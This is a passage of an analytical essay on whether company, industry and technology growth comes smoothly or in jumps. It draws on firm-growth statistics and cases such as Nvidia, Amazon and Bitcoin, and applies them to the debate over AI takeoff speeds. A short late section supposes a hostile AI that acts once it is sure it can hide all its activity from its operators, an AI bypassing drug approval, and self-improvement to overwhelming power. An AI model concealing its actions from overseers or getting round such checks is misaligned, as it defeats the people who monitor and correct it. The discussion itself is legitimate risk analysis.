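A power law in yearly growth factors isn't enough for one year to dominate a company's history. Yearly growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and the logarithm of a factor that follows a power law has an exponential distribution, whose tail is too thin for one large value to dominate the sum. In a company with ten such years and a very large final value, the best year would supply about 29 percent of the log growth on average. For one year to supply nearly all of it, log growth itself would need a heavy tail. A year of ten-thousandfold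 growth would then be only a few times rarer than a year of hundredfold growth.

One step can dominate more easily when gains add up instead of multiplying. A drug company's revenue is the sum of what its drugs earn, and if those earnings have a heavy tail, one drug may bring in most of the money. That drug's sales may still rise gradually.

The principle can also fail when steps depend on one another, as *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) discusses. In the extreme case where two steps are always equal, each contributes half the total. When a company grows fast for several years in a row, its yearly growth is closer to this case than to independent steps, so its gains are probably spread over those years.

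### Data that could tell the processes apart

Year-by-year growth can distinguish steady growth from rare jumps when final values can't. One simple measure is the share of a winner's total log growth that came in its best year. The table applies this measure to a company that reaches exactly 100 times its starting value.

| Process | Path to 100 times | Share of log growth in the best year |
|---|---|---|
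| Equal rates, unequal running times | 30% a year for nearly 18 years | 6% |
| Equal ages, unequal rates | 78% a year for 8 years | 13% |
| Unequal rates that slow with age | 3.5-fold in year 1, falling to 19% growth in year 8 | 27% |
| One leap | No growth except on one day | 100% |

The strongest evidence for a jump would be a company that grew slowly for several years and then made most of its gains in a single year. A high share of gains in the first year would not by itself prove a jump, since a company may start fast and then slow down.

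Growth records can also show whether the winners were predictable. In the equal-ages population, a company's growth rate in its first year is also its rate for the other seven. Under Gibrat's law with independent shocks, a good year does not help predict the next one, and in the one-leap population, nothing in the years before the leap predicts it. Researchers also need records of the companies that failed or stayed small, because the winners' early growth is only a useful signal if the other companies did not grow just as fast early on.

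Revenue is a better measure than share price of how smoothly a startup grows. Investors often update their estimate of a startup's value only when it raises money, which makes smooth growth look like a series of jumps. A company that grows 6 percent every month but raises money every two years would appear to quadruple in value at each round.

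## Whether companies and industries grow smoothly or in jumps

Yearly sales records show that companies grow less evenly than Neumann's model assumes. Gibrat's assumptions imply that yearly log growth follows a bell curve, so extreme years should be very rare. Companies have many more extreme years than that, and their fast growth rarely lasts. Yet most giant companies took years to grow from large to enormous. Industries grow more smoothly than the companies in them, though a few dominant companies can make an industry's growth less smooth than one might expect.

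### The tent-shaped curve of yearly growth

In *Scaling behavior in economics*, Amaral, Buldyrev and colleagues (1996) studied every listed American manufacturer from 1974 to 1993, expanding on a shorter paper they had published earlier that year. They grouped the companies by sales and charted how often each yearly log growth rate occurred. On a logarithmic vertical axis, the charts looked like a tent, with a sharp peak near the average and nearly straight sides, whereas a bell curve would look like a rounded arch.

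A tent-shaped distribution has more companies close to the average than a bell curve with the same standard deviation, and more very far from it. Under a bell curve, about one result in 370 is more than three standard deviations from the average, and one in 1.7 million is more than five. Under a tent, about one in 70 is more than three away, and one in 1,200 is more than five. Extreme results were slightly more common in the real data than under a tent.

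Mergers could produce some of these extreme years, since a company that buys a rival adds the rival's sales all at once. In *Explaining the Distribution of Firms Growth Rates*, Bottazzi and Secchi removed this effect by treating companies that merged or split as a single company. They followed 8,091 Italian manufacturers from 1989 to 1996. On a scale where 2 is a bell curve and 1 is a tent, the growth distribution for all the companies together scored 0.965, and only 15 of the 55 industries differed clearly from 1. When they measured growth over seven years instead of one, the score rose to 1.24, so good and bad years partly canceled out. Their sample left out companies that closed during the period, so it can't show how failures would change the curve.

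Bottazzi and Secchi explain the tent-shaped distribution of growth rates without relying on large shocks. In their model, companies compete for a limited number of business opportunities, and each one a company gets improves its chance of getting another. Each opportunity changes sales by a small random amount. Most companies get few opportunities in a year while some get a great many, so growth rates are much more unequal than they would be under a bell curve. An extraordinary year in this model consists of many small changes, so it could look smooth on a monthly chart.

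*Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth* (Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud, 2024) is the newest and largest of these studies. It covers 24,233 listed American companies from 1961 to 2020 and more than a million growth rates. In about one case in a thousand, sales grew or shrank by a factor of more than 150 in a year. Many of these companies probably had almost no sales to begin with, like a drug developer receiving its first licensing payment.

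Pooling stable companies with volatile ones can also create heavy tails, even if no company has a year that is unusual for that company. Moran and colleagues tested this by dividing each company's growth by the size of its usual swings. If every company's growth followed a bell curve, the rescaled results would too, but their tails remained heavy, even among the largest companies. This is fairly good evidence that companies have years well out of line with their own history. But the average company had only about twelve years of data, and some may have been more volatile in one decade than in another.

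### Larger companies are steadier

The spread of growth rates shrinks slowly as companies get larger. Amaral and colleagues found that the standard deviation of yearly growth is proportional to sales raised to the power -0.20, so the spread halves only when companies are 32 times as large. If companies were made up of equal-sized divisions that grew and shrank independently, the spread would halve when they were four times as large.

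Moran and colleagues sorted listed companies into 25 groups by size. Among the smallest companies, sales typically rose or fell by a factor of about 3.4 in a year. Among the largest, they typically rose or fell by about 24 percent. It is therefore fairly ordinary for a very small listed company to double its sales in a year, but remarkable for a very large one.

Growth over several years is also more extreme than a bell curve would predict. *Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) gives five-year sales growth for American listed companies from 1950 to 2024. Those that started with $2 billion to $5 billion in sales, in 2024 dollars, grew by an average of 7.0 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 10.6 points. About one in a thousand grew by 55 to 60 percent a year, while a bell curve would predict almost none. But in more than 16,400 five-year periods that began with sales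 of at least $6.5 billion, no company grew by as much as 73 percent a year, enough to multiply its sales by about 15. These periods overlap, so they are less independent evidence than their number suggests.

In a follow-up to that report, Morgan Stanley notes that most of the all-time leaders in sales growth got there by buying other companies. An acquisition makes the buyer's revenue jump but leaves the two companies' combined sales roughly unchanged.

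### How long fast growth lasts

Most companies that grow fast don't keep it up for long. Daunfeldt and Halvarsson (2015), in *Are high-growth firms one-hit wonders?*, examined 432,689 observations of Swedish companies from 1998 to 2008. The fast growers had been slowing down over the three years before their surge, and they were very unlikely to repeat it. Such a surge comes close to a jump in the strict sense, because it reversed the earlier trend.

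Growth patterns differ with a company's age, and startups are younger than most companies. *Bursting into life* (Coad, Daunfeldt and Halvarsson, 2018) used records of all Swedish limited companies, including the very young ones that many databases miss. In a company's first five years or so, a year of good growth makes another more likely. In older companies, a good year tends to precede a worse one. For their first few years, then, companies behave somewhat like the invented population in which each company kept its own growth rate.

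*High-growth firms* (2026), a report by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, finds a similar mix of bursts and persistence. One of its definitions of fast growth requires at least ten employees and growth of 20 percent a year for three years. Fewer than 5 percent of firms ever meet definitions this strict. The average fast grower spends about 15 percent of its life growing fast, in spells that last 4.5 years on average. A firm's investment and management were poor predictors of when its first spell would begin, but having one spell strongly predicted having more.

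The length of these spells partly depends on how the regulator measures growth. A firm that grows 73 percent in one year and not at all in the years around it averages 20 percent a year over any three-year period that includes that year. It can therefore qualify in three overlapping periods after a single good year, so a multi-year spell doesn't prove that growth was steady.

Rankings of fast-growing companies show the same problem. *Your Company Is on a High-Growth List!* (Waikar, 2024) reports that George Foster of Stanford and his colleagues found that only 30 percent of ranked companies stay on the list for a second year, and fewer than 10 percent for a third. The rankings measure revenue growth over three or four years. Foster says that if they measured it over one year, fewer than 5 percent would stay for a second year. Some of this turnover comes from companies that stop submitting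 figures once their growth slows, and some from the timing of sales. A company that signs its first big customer in January instead of December will report a poor year followed by a spectacular one, even if its business has hardly changed.

These studies are evidence against any model in which a company grows fast for its whole life. But they describe typical fast growers, and the huge winners that dominate venture returns are far too rare to affect the averages.

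### The fastest growers from $1 billion to $100 billion

In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, examined how unusual OpenAI's growth was. It found four other American companies in the past fifty years that had gone from less than $1 billion in yearly revenue to more than $10 billion within three years: Google, Uber, the vaccine maker Moderna and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy. Only Google went on to reach $100 billion.

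Growing from $10 billion to $100 billion took much longer. Epoch AI found seven American companies that did it in ten years or less. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years each, and Google took the full ten. The seven grew at a median rate of about 30 percent a year over that stretch. The fastest company that Epoch AI found outside the United States was ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which took five years.

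Epoch AI also looked for companies that more than doubled their revenue in one year from a base above $10 billion. Besides Nvidia, which did so twice, it found only Gilead Sciences and Cheniere. Gilead's revenue rose from $11 billion in 2013 to $25 billion in 2014, thanks to a new hepatitis C drug. Cheniere's rose from $16 billion in 2021 to $33 billion in 2022, when gas prices spiked. Both companies' revenues leveled off and then fell over the next two years.

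Moderna's revenue made a more extreme jump, from $0.8 billion in 2020 to $18.5 billion in 2021, as governments bought its Covid vaccine. By 2024 it had fallen to about $3 billion. Cheniere's first surge began after it opened a gas export terminal in 2016, much as the hypothetical toll bridges began earning money only once they opened.

These companies' revenue did jump, but the jumps are weak evidence about the pace of invention. A regulator can approve a drug on a single day after ten years of gradual research, and a gas exporter can double its revenue without improving anything if the price of gas doubles. Google's revenue depended more on attracting users and advertisers, which it did year after year. Its record is therefore better evidence of how a widely used software product spreads, although Google is only one company.

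Epoch AI had no complete database of company revenues, so it searched informally, mainly by asking three AI models for examples and checking some of the answers by hand. It may have missed companies, and it asked readers to send in any they knew of. It left out growth that came mainly from mergers. A company that went from $28 billion to $130 billion in two years would also be hard to spot in a list of climbs from $10 billion to $100 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) later reported that by August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were growing about as fast as any company of their size ever had, or faster.

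### Nvidia's two best years

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, did almost exactly that. Its annual accounts show that revenue rose thirteenfold in seven years, from $9.7 billion in fiscal 2018, which ended in January 2018, to $130.5 billion in fiscal 2025. (Epoch AI dates the rise slightly differently and counts eight years.) Revenue more than doubled in each of the last two of those years, from $27.0 billion in fiscal 2023 to $60.9 billion in fiscal 2024, and then again in fiscal 2025.

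Those two years accounted for $103.5 billion of the total rise of $120.8 billion, or 86 percent. They accounted for about 61 percent of the log growth, or ln(130.5/27.0) out of ln(130.5/9.7). The last column of the table shows what the last two years would have contributed if Nvidia had grown at a constant rate of about 45 percent a year.

| Measure | Share of Nvidia's rise in its two best years | Share in the last two years under steady growth |
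|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 86% | 57% |
| Log growth | 61% | 29% |

Steady growth would also have put more than half of the dollar increase in the last two years, so the dollar figure is weak evidence of a jump. The log figure is lower but is stronger evidence, because it is twice what steady growth would have produced. Nvidia's revenue had also been flat in fiscal 2023, so nobody could have predicted the next two years by extending the curve.

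Quarterly figures show the timing of the break more precisely. Revenue rose 88 percent in one quarter in mid-2023, from $7.2 billion to $13.5 billion, and then by between 12 and 34 percent in each of the next six quarters. The company's growth therefore combines one jump with a long, steep climb. The jump came because many companies suddenly wanted large numbers of its chips after the success of ChatGPT, not because the chips had improved by a similar amount in three months.

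### When a few companies dominate an industry

An industry's total sales should grow more smoothly than a single company's, because one company's good year can offset another's bad one. How much more smoothly depends on how unequal the companies are in size. The economist Xavier Gabaix worked this out in 2011 for whole economies, and the same mathematics applies to an industry.

Suppose an industry has N companies whose annual sales growth varies independently, each with a standard deviation of 20 percent. If they are all the same size, the standard deviation of the industry's annual sales growth is 20 percent divided by √N, which is 0.02 percent for a million companies.

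If the companies differ in size, each one's change counts in proportion to its share of sales, and the standard deviation of the total is 20 percent times the square root of the sum of the squared shares. Suppose the second-largest company is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third the size, and so on, which corresponds to a tail exponent of about 1. The largest company's share is then roughly 1/(ln N + 0.58), and the standard deviation of the total is about 20 percent × 1.28/(ln N + 0.58). Because ln N grows slowly, adding companies reduces the standard deviation only slightly.

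| Number of companies | Yearly swing in the total, equal companies | Yearly swing in the total, very unequal companies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.20% | 2.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 1.8% |

In the unequal industry with a million companies, the largest has about 7 percent of all sales but causes about 61 percent of the variance. *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"* (2026) describes the effective number of independent contributors as small. This resembles the single big jump principle, since one member of a heavy-tailed group can dominate the sum.

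The effect still matters when sizes are somewhat less unequal than this. For a tail exponent a between 1 and 2, the swing in the total shrinks in proportion to N^(-(1 - 1/a)), where N is the number of companies. At a = 1.2, a million companies reduce the swing by a factor of about 10, compared with 1,000 if they were all the same size.

Moran and colleagues applied the same idea inside companies, treating each one as a collection of business lines of very unequal size. This might explain why large companies are less steady than one would expect. The slow decline in the spread of growth rates as companies get larger implies a tail exponent of about 1.25 for business-line size, but the variation in volatility among companies of similar size implies about 4.6. Because these estimates conflict, unequal business lines can't fully explain how companies grow, though Gabaix's mathematics still holds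 for any group of independent companies.

*Universal features in the growth dynamics of complex organizations* finds that national growth rates have the same tent-shaped distribution as company growth rates, and that their spread shrinks about as slowly with size. Adding up many activities therefore doesn't guarantee that the total grows smoothly.

This weakens the assumption in the takeoff debate that a large industry must progress smoothly because so many people work in it. If a few companies do most of the business, unexpected changes in their growth also change the industry's growth. But the effect is limited, since in the industry of a million unequal companies, the largest would have to grow about fifteenfold in a year to double the industry's total by itself.

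### Entrants and established companies

Startups could still cause most progress, even if they take years to become large. The economists Daniel Garcia-Macia, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow tested this in 2019 with employment records for American private businesses outside farming from 1983 to 2013. They estimated how much productivity growth came from new companies and how much from established ones. They also estimated how much came from new kinds of product, from better versions that replaced rivals' products, and from companies improving their own products.

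Nobody can observe all these innovations directly, so the economists inferred them from changes in employment. When a company takes a market from a rival, it tends to gain many jobs at once while the rival loses many. When a company makes a modest improvement to its own product, its employment usually changes less. If most growth came from companies taking rivals' markets, very large job gains and losses would be more common than they are in the records.

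"How Destructive Is Innovation?" concludes that most US productivity growth came from established companies, because companies less than five years old employed too few people to have caused most of it. It also concludes that established companies' improvements to their own products contributed more than displacing rivals did.

This supports the gradualist view of ordinary economic growth, but "established" covers many companies that were recently startups. The definition counts Google as established from 2003, before most of its growth. Employment may also understate the effect of a young software company that changes an industry with a few hundred staff. And an average across the whole economy over thirty years is weak evidence about the rare industry that a newcomer transforms.

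### The 2021 exchange about startups

Christiano's model allows leaps in fields where few people work, but predicts smooth progress in crowded ones. In online comments on the 2021 debate, one reader objected that this prediction depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. When a startup beats large companies, a defender of the model can always say that nobody else was working on its particular problem. The Wright brothers worked in an uncrowded field if the field is heavier-than-air flight, but in a busier one if it includes balloons and airships. If a small group built transformative AI with some new "Technology X", the defender could say that few people had been working on Technology X, even though AI as a whole was crowded.

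Christiano replied that his prediction was about technology in general. He said that some startups do make rapid, unexpected progress toward a valuable technical goal, but that they account for a very small share of total technological progress by any measure. He asked whether the commenter really thought much of the progress in solar panels, rockets or semiconductors had been abrupt. If not, he said, there should be some reason why AI would differ.

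The commenter answered that new ideas often change the speed of progress without causing an immediate leap. Solar panels, for example, had to be invented and didn't gradually evolve from another technology. Christiano agreed that new technologies appear, but argued that they usually start out worse than what they replace and that, in important fields, people notice and invest in them well before they catch up. An observer can then see two smooth curves approaching each other and predict roughly when they will cross.

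Another participant pointed out that progress looks jumpier in a narrower field, because a broad field averages over many parts. If 100 equally important technologies make up a field and one doubles in value overnight, that technology has jumped but the field has grown by only 1 percent. Startup growth likewise looks less like a jump on the scale of the world, since even the most successful startups had not reached a trillion dollars within a decade.

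The first commenter replied that the effects of technologies have a heavy tail, so averaging over a broad field would still leave a lot of jumpiness. Gabaix's result supports this reply. If the most important technology accounts for 7 percent of a field's value, doubling its value raises the field's total by 7 percent. If it accounts for half, doubling it raises the total by 50 percent. Averaging over a broader field therefore guarantees smoothness only when no single part can become dominant, which is what the two sides dispute about AI.

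The commenter also questioned whether crowding makes progress smooth. People may crowd into a field because it offers many small, profitable improvements, and avoid one that offers only a few large ones. Crowding would then be evidence that small improvements are available now, but it wouldn't rule out a large discovery later. This is a serious problem for Christiano's argument because historical data on crowded fields would look the same under either explanation.

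Fixing the boundary before looking at the results can limit the boundary problem. Christiano's criterion of a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling does this by covering all of world output. This prevents anyone from redefining the field after a surprise, but it also leaves out jumps in technologies that are still too small to affect the total.

### The pooled return on all startups

Another proposal in the exchange was to judge startups by their combined return, counting failures as well as winners. If all startups together returned 100 percent a year while the rest of the economy returned 5 percent, the idea that people quickly find and fund valuable opportunities would be badly wrong. A combined return of 10 percent would make startups look like an ordinary risky investment.

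In the Norwegian records, angel investors' stakes returned an average of 2.0 times the money invested, including stakes not yet sold. If each stake had been held for five years, that would be about 15 percent a year, much closer to the ordinary case than to the strange one. This estimate is rough, partly because the average gives small and large investments equal weight, while a pooled return would weight them by the money invested.

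The commenter who had raised the boundary objection didn't see what returns had to do with the question, because expected progress can be smooth while actual progress is jumpy. Investors may be right about the average value of a hundred attempts to build an airplane, yet the attempt that works can still change the world suddenly.

This reply seems right. The three invented populations in the previous section have the same spread of final multiples, so apart from chance they have the same pooled multiple, even though the companies in one of them grow only in sudden jumps. The pooled return can be used to test whether investors systematically overlook valuable startups, but not to find out how any of those startups grew.

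### Discontinuities in the history of technology

AI Impacts looked for sudden leaps in measures of technology, such as the speed of an Atlantic crossing or the power of explosives. It measured each leap by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Across 38 trends, it found ten events that clearly produced a leap of at least 100 years.

Many of these leaps were in measures that matter less than they seem to. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, sent a shell about 40 kilometers up, roughly six times higher than any human-made object had gone before, but it frightened people more than it affected the war. It is easier to leap ahead on one feature of a weapon than on its overall usefulness. Similarly, it may be easier for an AI system to leap ahead on one test than in economic value.

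Other leaps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. Airplanes had been improving step by step for years before the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic in 1919. Ships held the speed record for the crossing until an airplane could fly that far, and the first one that could was already much faster than any ship, so the record jumped. People who expect a sudden AI takeoff can point to this case, since AI might likewise cross a threshold of generality after years of steady improvement. AI Impacts also examined AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system that many people consider a breakthrough in AI, but didn't include it on the list.

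AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends that might contain a discontinuity, so dividing ten events by 38 trends, which gives 26 percent, doesn't measure the chance that a typical technology will have one. If 1,000 trends existed and 12 of them contained a large leap, a search that found ten of those 12, along with 28 smooth trends, would also give ten out of 38, although the true rate would be 1.2 percent. The choice of trend line adds uncertainty too, because a rise that looks sudden against a straight line may be unremarkable against an exponential curve.

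The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to estimate the true rate of leaps by surveying technologies he had not first checked for them, and got 24 percent. A simple gradualist view would suggest a lower figure. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who took part in the 2021 discussions, argued that the figure for AI should be lower, perhaps 5 percent, because people had already worked on AI for about sixty years and he saw nothing in it comparable to the entirely new physics behind nuclear weapons. Sempere's figure also covers leaps at any point in a technology's history, while the discontinuity view predicts one around the time AI reaches human-level ability.

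## The argument that winners have no close predecessors

In *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano claims that someone usually builds a slightly worse version of a thing first, and that the worse version is nearly as useful. The gradualist view depends on both claims. He also argues that if a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and profited from it in the meantime.

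Yudkowsky mainly attacks the second claim. In 2021 he asked for an example of an earlier company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and by then had a tenth of Amazon's market value. He also asked for an earlier paper that had all but one of the ideas of Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, and that had led, a year before Bitcoin, to a cryptocurrency with a tenth as many transactions.

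His argument can be broken into five steps:

1. A great success often has precursors that contain nearly all of its ideas.
2. Nearly all of the ideas may produce much less than nearly all of the capability.
3. Nearly all of the capability may bring much less than nearly all of the market success.
4. Nearly all of the market success may have much less than nearly all of the effect on the world.
5. Therefore an AI with 95 percent of the ideas behind a world-changing AI may have less than a tenth of its effect.

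A large gap at any one of steps 2 to 4 is enough for the conclusion, but it matters which step has the gap, because Christiano's claim is about capability. He told Yudkowsky that he had no strong view about whether precursors would contain 90 percent of the technology, but he expected earlier systems to be able to do practically the same things as the one that transforms the world. He can accept that a machine missing one vital part may be useless, as long as some cruder machine was already doing nearly the same job.

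Yudkowsky uses AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion Go player in 2016, to argue that capability can jump without many new ideas. He thinks it added few ideas to earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in how well computers played Go. Christiano estimated that the leap equaled a few years of progress. He saw it as the kind he expects in a small field, because a large laboratory had taken over from individual programmers.

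### Amazon and the earlier online bookshops

Amazon had a predecessor with most of its original ideas. Charles Stack founded Book Stacks Unlimited in Cleveland in 1992, two years before Bezos founded Amazon, according to History of Information. Customers first reached it by dialing in to a bulletin board, and later through the website Books.com. It offered 500,000 titles, a search function, staff recommendations and forums where readers discussed books. The History of the Web's *Book Stacks Unlimited* dates the website to a year before Amazon's. Fortune (1996) described Bezos's plan as carrying many times more books than an ordinary store, which Book Stacks was already doing.

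In December 1996, the Los Angeles Times article *Let Your Fingers Do Your Book Shopping* described Amazon as neither the first online bookseller nor necessarily the cheapest. It credited Book Stacks with 425,000 titles and Britain's Internet Book Shop with 912,000. Amazon had 125 employees and no profits, but it said its sales had grown 34 percent a month for 16 months. Growth at that rate, starting soon after Amazon sold its first book in July 1995, would have multiplied sales by about 108. The growth figure comes from Amazon and could hide uneven months, but it describes rapid growth over many months rather than a single jump.

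Amazon and Book Stacks therefore seem to have differed more in market success than in capability. Both companies could take an order over the internet for any of several hundred thousand books. Amazon may have done this better in ways that these descriptions leave out, but nothing in them suggests that Book Stacks was missing one crucial idea that it needed to work.

A near-copy of Amazon could also do fairly well at first. Barnes & Noble, the bookstore chain, opened an online shop in 1997, and Knowledge at Wharton's *It's a Page Turner* puts the shop's 1998 revenue at $61.8 million, about a tenth of Amazon's $610 million that year. Because the shop came after Amazon, it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's question as he put it, but its revenue is evidence against the idea that a close imitation of Amazon was worth almost nothing.

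Yudkowsky asked about market value in 2021, after 25 years of compounding. Suppose Amazon's market value had grown 30 percent a year from 1996 to 2021, and a rival that started at the same value had grown 18.5 percent a year. The rival would have ended with a tenth of Amazon's value, despite growing faster than most companies.

Amazon's ideas also changed. Books were its largest product category as recently as 2008, according to Publishers Weekly's *20 Years of Amazon.com Bookselling* (2015), but by 2015 their share of its revenue was shrinking as the total approached $100 billion. Amazon had also added customer reviews, page previews and sales by outside merchants. A good online bookshop in 1995 therefore had few of the ideas behind Amazon in 2021, even though it had most of those behind Amazon at the time. The company with 95 percent of the ideas behind Amazon in 2021 was Amazon in 2020,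 which had 82 percent of the sales. A predecessor gives the world the same warning whether or not it is the same company as the winner.

### Google and the earlier search engines

Google had successful predecessors. AltaVista opened in December 1995, almost three years before Google became a company, and was soon one of the most popular search engines. Google ranked pages partly by the links pointing to them, which gave better results, and users switched to it. This was a real improvement, but people had already been searching the web usefully for years.

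The idea that made Google rich also had a predecessor. GoTo.com, later called Overture, began auctioning advertisements beside search results in 1998. Its revenue in 2002 was $668 million, compared with Google's $440 million. In 2003 Yahoo agreed to buy Overture for about $1.6 billion, or 7 percent of Google's $23 billion value when it went public a year later. Overture lacked a search engine as good as Google's, so it didn't have 95 percent of Google's ideas. Its price was still close to a tenth of Google's value, a level that Yudkowsky says companies with 95 percent of the ideas don't reach.

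### Bitcoin and earlier digital money

Bitcoin is a better example for Yudkowsky. In 1998 Wei Dai proposed a digital currency called b-money, and Nick Szabo devised a similar one called bit gold. Both shared important ideas with Bitcoin, but neither became a working currency. They lacked a practical way for strangers' computers to agree on which payments came first without trusting a central operator. Bitcoin solved this problem in 2008. The earlier designs were close to Bitcoin in their ideas but not in capability, because a currency whose design almost solves this problem still doesn't work.

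Other digital money worked, but it relied on a central company. The best known example, e-gold, opened in 1996 and handled about $2 billion in payments a year at its peak. American prosecutors charged its operators in 2007. Yudkowsky argued that making e-gold 10 percent better would not have helped, because it was already illegal. In his view, small amounts of cleverness fail in the modern economy, and only enough to get around the rules succeeds, as it did with Bitcoin. Legal barriers would then be a second reason that capability does not translate directly into market success.

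Bitcoin's effect on the world, however, grew gradually. The network started in January 2009, and the first well-known purchase with it came in May 2010, when a programmer in Florida paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas. The total value of all bitcoins did not pass $1 trillion until 2021. E-gold, an earlier form of digital money, was used far more in 2006 than Bitcoin was in 2009.

This slow start fits a wider pattern described in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022), which finds that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value and that improvement is then very fast. Korzekwa also finds that lesser-known advances precede many of the famous ones. He did not check rigorously how widely these patterns hold. If they do hold for AI, discovering a missing idea could suddenly increase what AI can do in principle, but the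 first system to use it would probably be too crude to transform the world. People would then have warning for as long as it took to improve that system, which could be much less than Bitcoin's twelve years.

### How markets magnify small differences

Carl Shulman, a researcher who took part in the 2021 discussions, explained how small differences in ability or quality can lead to huge differences in reward. In a winner-take-all market, most customers choose the best product even if it is only slightly better. Recordings and software let one person's work reach everyone, which is why top musicians earn so much. A company that does well early also has more to invest later, so its gains compound.

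Shulman therefore expects the leader in a new technology to be months to a few years ahead of its followers, and a few companies, often with one clearly dominant, to hold most of the market. If he is right, Amazon's market value, like Thiel's return on Facebook, is weak evidence of how far ahead the company's technology was.

The economists Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier measured a similar effect in the pay of chief executives. In their model, companies compete for managers, and a manager's talent raises a company's value by a certain percentage. The same talent is worth more in a larger company, so the largest company hires the best manager, the second largest hires the second best, and so on. In the simplest version, the rule for pay is

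w'(n) = C × S(n) × T'(n),

where n is the rank of both manager and company, w is pay, S is the company's size, T is talent and C is a constant. The difference in pay between neighboring ranks is therefore the difference in talent multiplied by the size of the company.

Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), estimate that replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best would raise a company's value by only 0.016 percent, yet the best is paid over 500 percent more. The switch would add $80 million to the value of a $500 billion company but only $320,000 to that of a $2 billion company. In their model, pay follows a power law in rank n. Since pay differs about sixfold between first and 250th, and the cube root of 250 is about 6.3, pay falls roughly as n^(-1/3).

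The estimate assumes that companies pay for talent in a competitive market, which is disputed. Cremers and Grinstein (2014), in *Does the Market for CEO Talent Explain Controversial CEO Pay Practices?*, describe a continuing debate between scholars who hold this view and others who think pay mostly reflects executives' bargaining power. If the second group is right, differences in pay are a poor guide to differences in talent. Later data partly support the model. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, found that average company value fell 17 percent and pay fell 28 percent from 2007 to 2009. Over the next two years, value rose 19 percent and pay rose 22 percent.

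Even if the estimate is right, it has limited bearing on Amazon. Gabaix and Landier take the sizes of companies as given and ask what a better manager would add to one of them. They don't explain why some companies became so large, and replacing the manager of an established company is very different from founding one. Their result does show that a reward several times larger need not reflect a large difference in ability, so the market values in Yudkowsky's examples don't by themselves establish a gap in capability.

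### Whether the effects of AI would be magnified too

Yudkowsky could accept all of this, because his conclusion is about effects. If a slightly better search engine can take most of the market, a slightly better AI might take most of the power. If Amazon's success came from the magnification of a small advantage, then nearly equal capabilities can have very unequal effects, which seems to contradict Christiano's second claim.

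But winner-take-all competition mainly hurts rivals that exist alongside the winner, and an earlier product had no better rival in its own time. Suppose ten search engines came out a year apart, each 5 percent better than the last, and the newest always took 90 percent of users. In any year, outcomes would be extremely unequal, and each company would lose most of its users when the next one arrived. Yet the search engine most people use would improve by only 5 percent a year.

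Christiano applies the same reasoning to AI. He argues that if one system could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, a system from years earlier could have done so in a month, and would have got there first. Competition would then magnify small advantages and so determine which company or country comes out ahead, and perhaps by how much, but it would not make the first large effects of AI arrive without warning.

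Thresholds are different, because they hold back predecessors as well as rivals. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a hostile AI that could hide only 95 percent of its activity would do nothing, because it would expect its operators to catch it, while one that was sure it could hide everything might act. Similarly, he argues that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval takes many months, but an AI that could bypass approval would change a great deal. Self-sustaining feedback, as in the nuclear pile, would be another threshold.

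Competition can remove some thresholds. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander imagines a company that designs brilliant products for years but has no sales department. When it opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions of units. He uses the story to explain Christiano's view that such a jump requires managers to ignore an obvious source of profit for years, and that AI companies are unlikely to do so. The argument works for obstacles that companies can see and fix, but it is much weaker for laws they can't change or an idea nobody has had, such as the one missing from b-money.

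Amazon and Google are poor evidence for a sudden takeoff, because their dominance is what one would expect from competition and compounding. Bitcoin is somewhat better evidence, since it did cross a threshold. Yudkowsky acknowledges that even if no company with 90 percent of Amazon's website had 10 percent of its value, whole industries sometimes make money on the way to their most important invention. For example, an AI company might sell a superhuman translator for six months before someone built an AI that could end the world. He doubts that those six months would change the outcome.

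### The Sparse World Hypothesis

Yudkowsky also argued that exceptional people have no near-equals. He said that Steve Jobs had looked for a successor at Apple with 90 percent of his taste in product design and had failed, even though he could offer almost unlimited money and status. A successful founder had told Yudkowsky that he would pay $100 million for someone who could do 80 percent of what he did. Yudkowsky himself had written a long series of essays on reasoning, partly in the hope that readers with abilities like his would take up and extend his work on AI, but he thought this had largely failed.

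From these cases he drew the "Sparse World Hypothesis", that people near the top of a field have far fewer people of similar ability around them than one would expect in a population of eight billion. He explained this by arguing that reaching the top requires passing many thresholds at once, after which skills build on one another. If gradualism fails even for humans, who are numerous and have very similar brains, he saw little reason to trust it for AI projects, which are fewer and differ more.

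The evidence about Jobs is thin. When Richard Ngo, an AI researcher in the discussion, asked for a source, Yudkowsky said he was recalling what the philosopher Nick Beckstead had just told him in person. Ngo also noted that Apple's share price looked healthy. The company was worth about $350 billion when Tim Cook took over in August 2011 and more than $2 trillion by the time of the exchange. This growth suggests that Apple could prosper without a near-copy of Jobs, though it doesn't show that Cook had Jobs's taste. Yudkowsky's complaint was that Apple no longer demanded important changes to the iPhone's design.

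A failed search is also weak evidence that nobody suitable exists. One reader of the published discussion pointed out that Apple could hardly test a candidate without putting them in charge of a hugely valuable company, and that a second Steve Jobs would probably rather start his own company.

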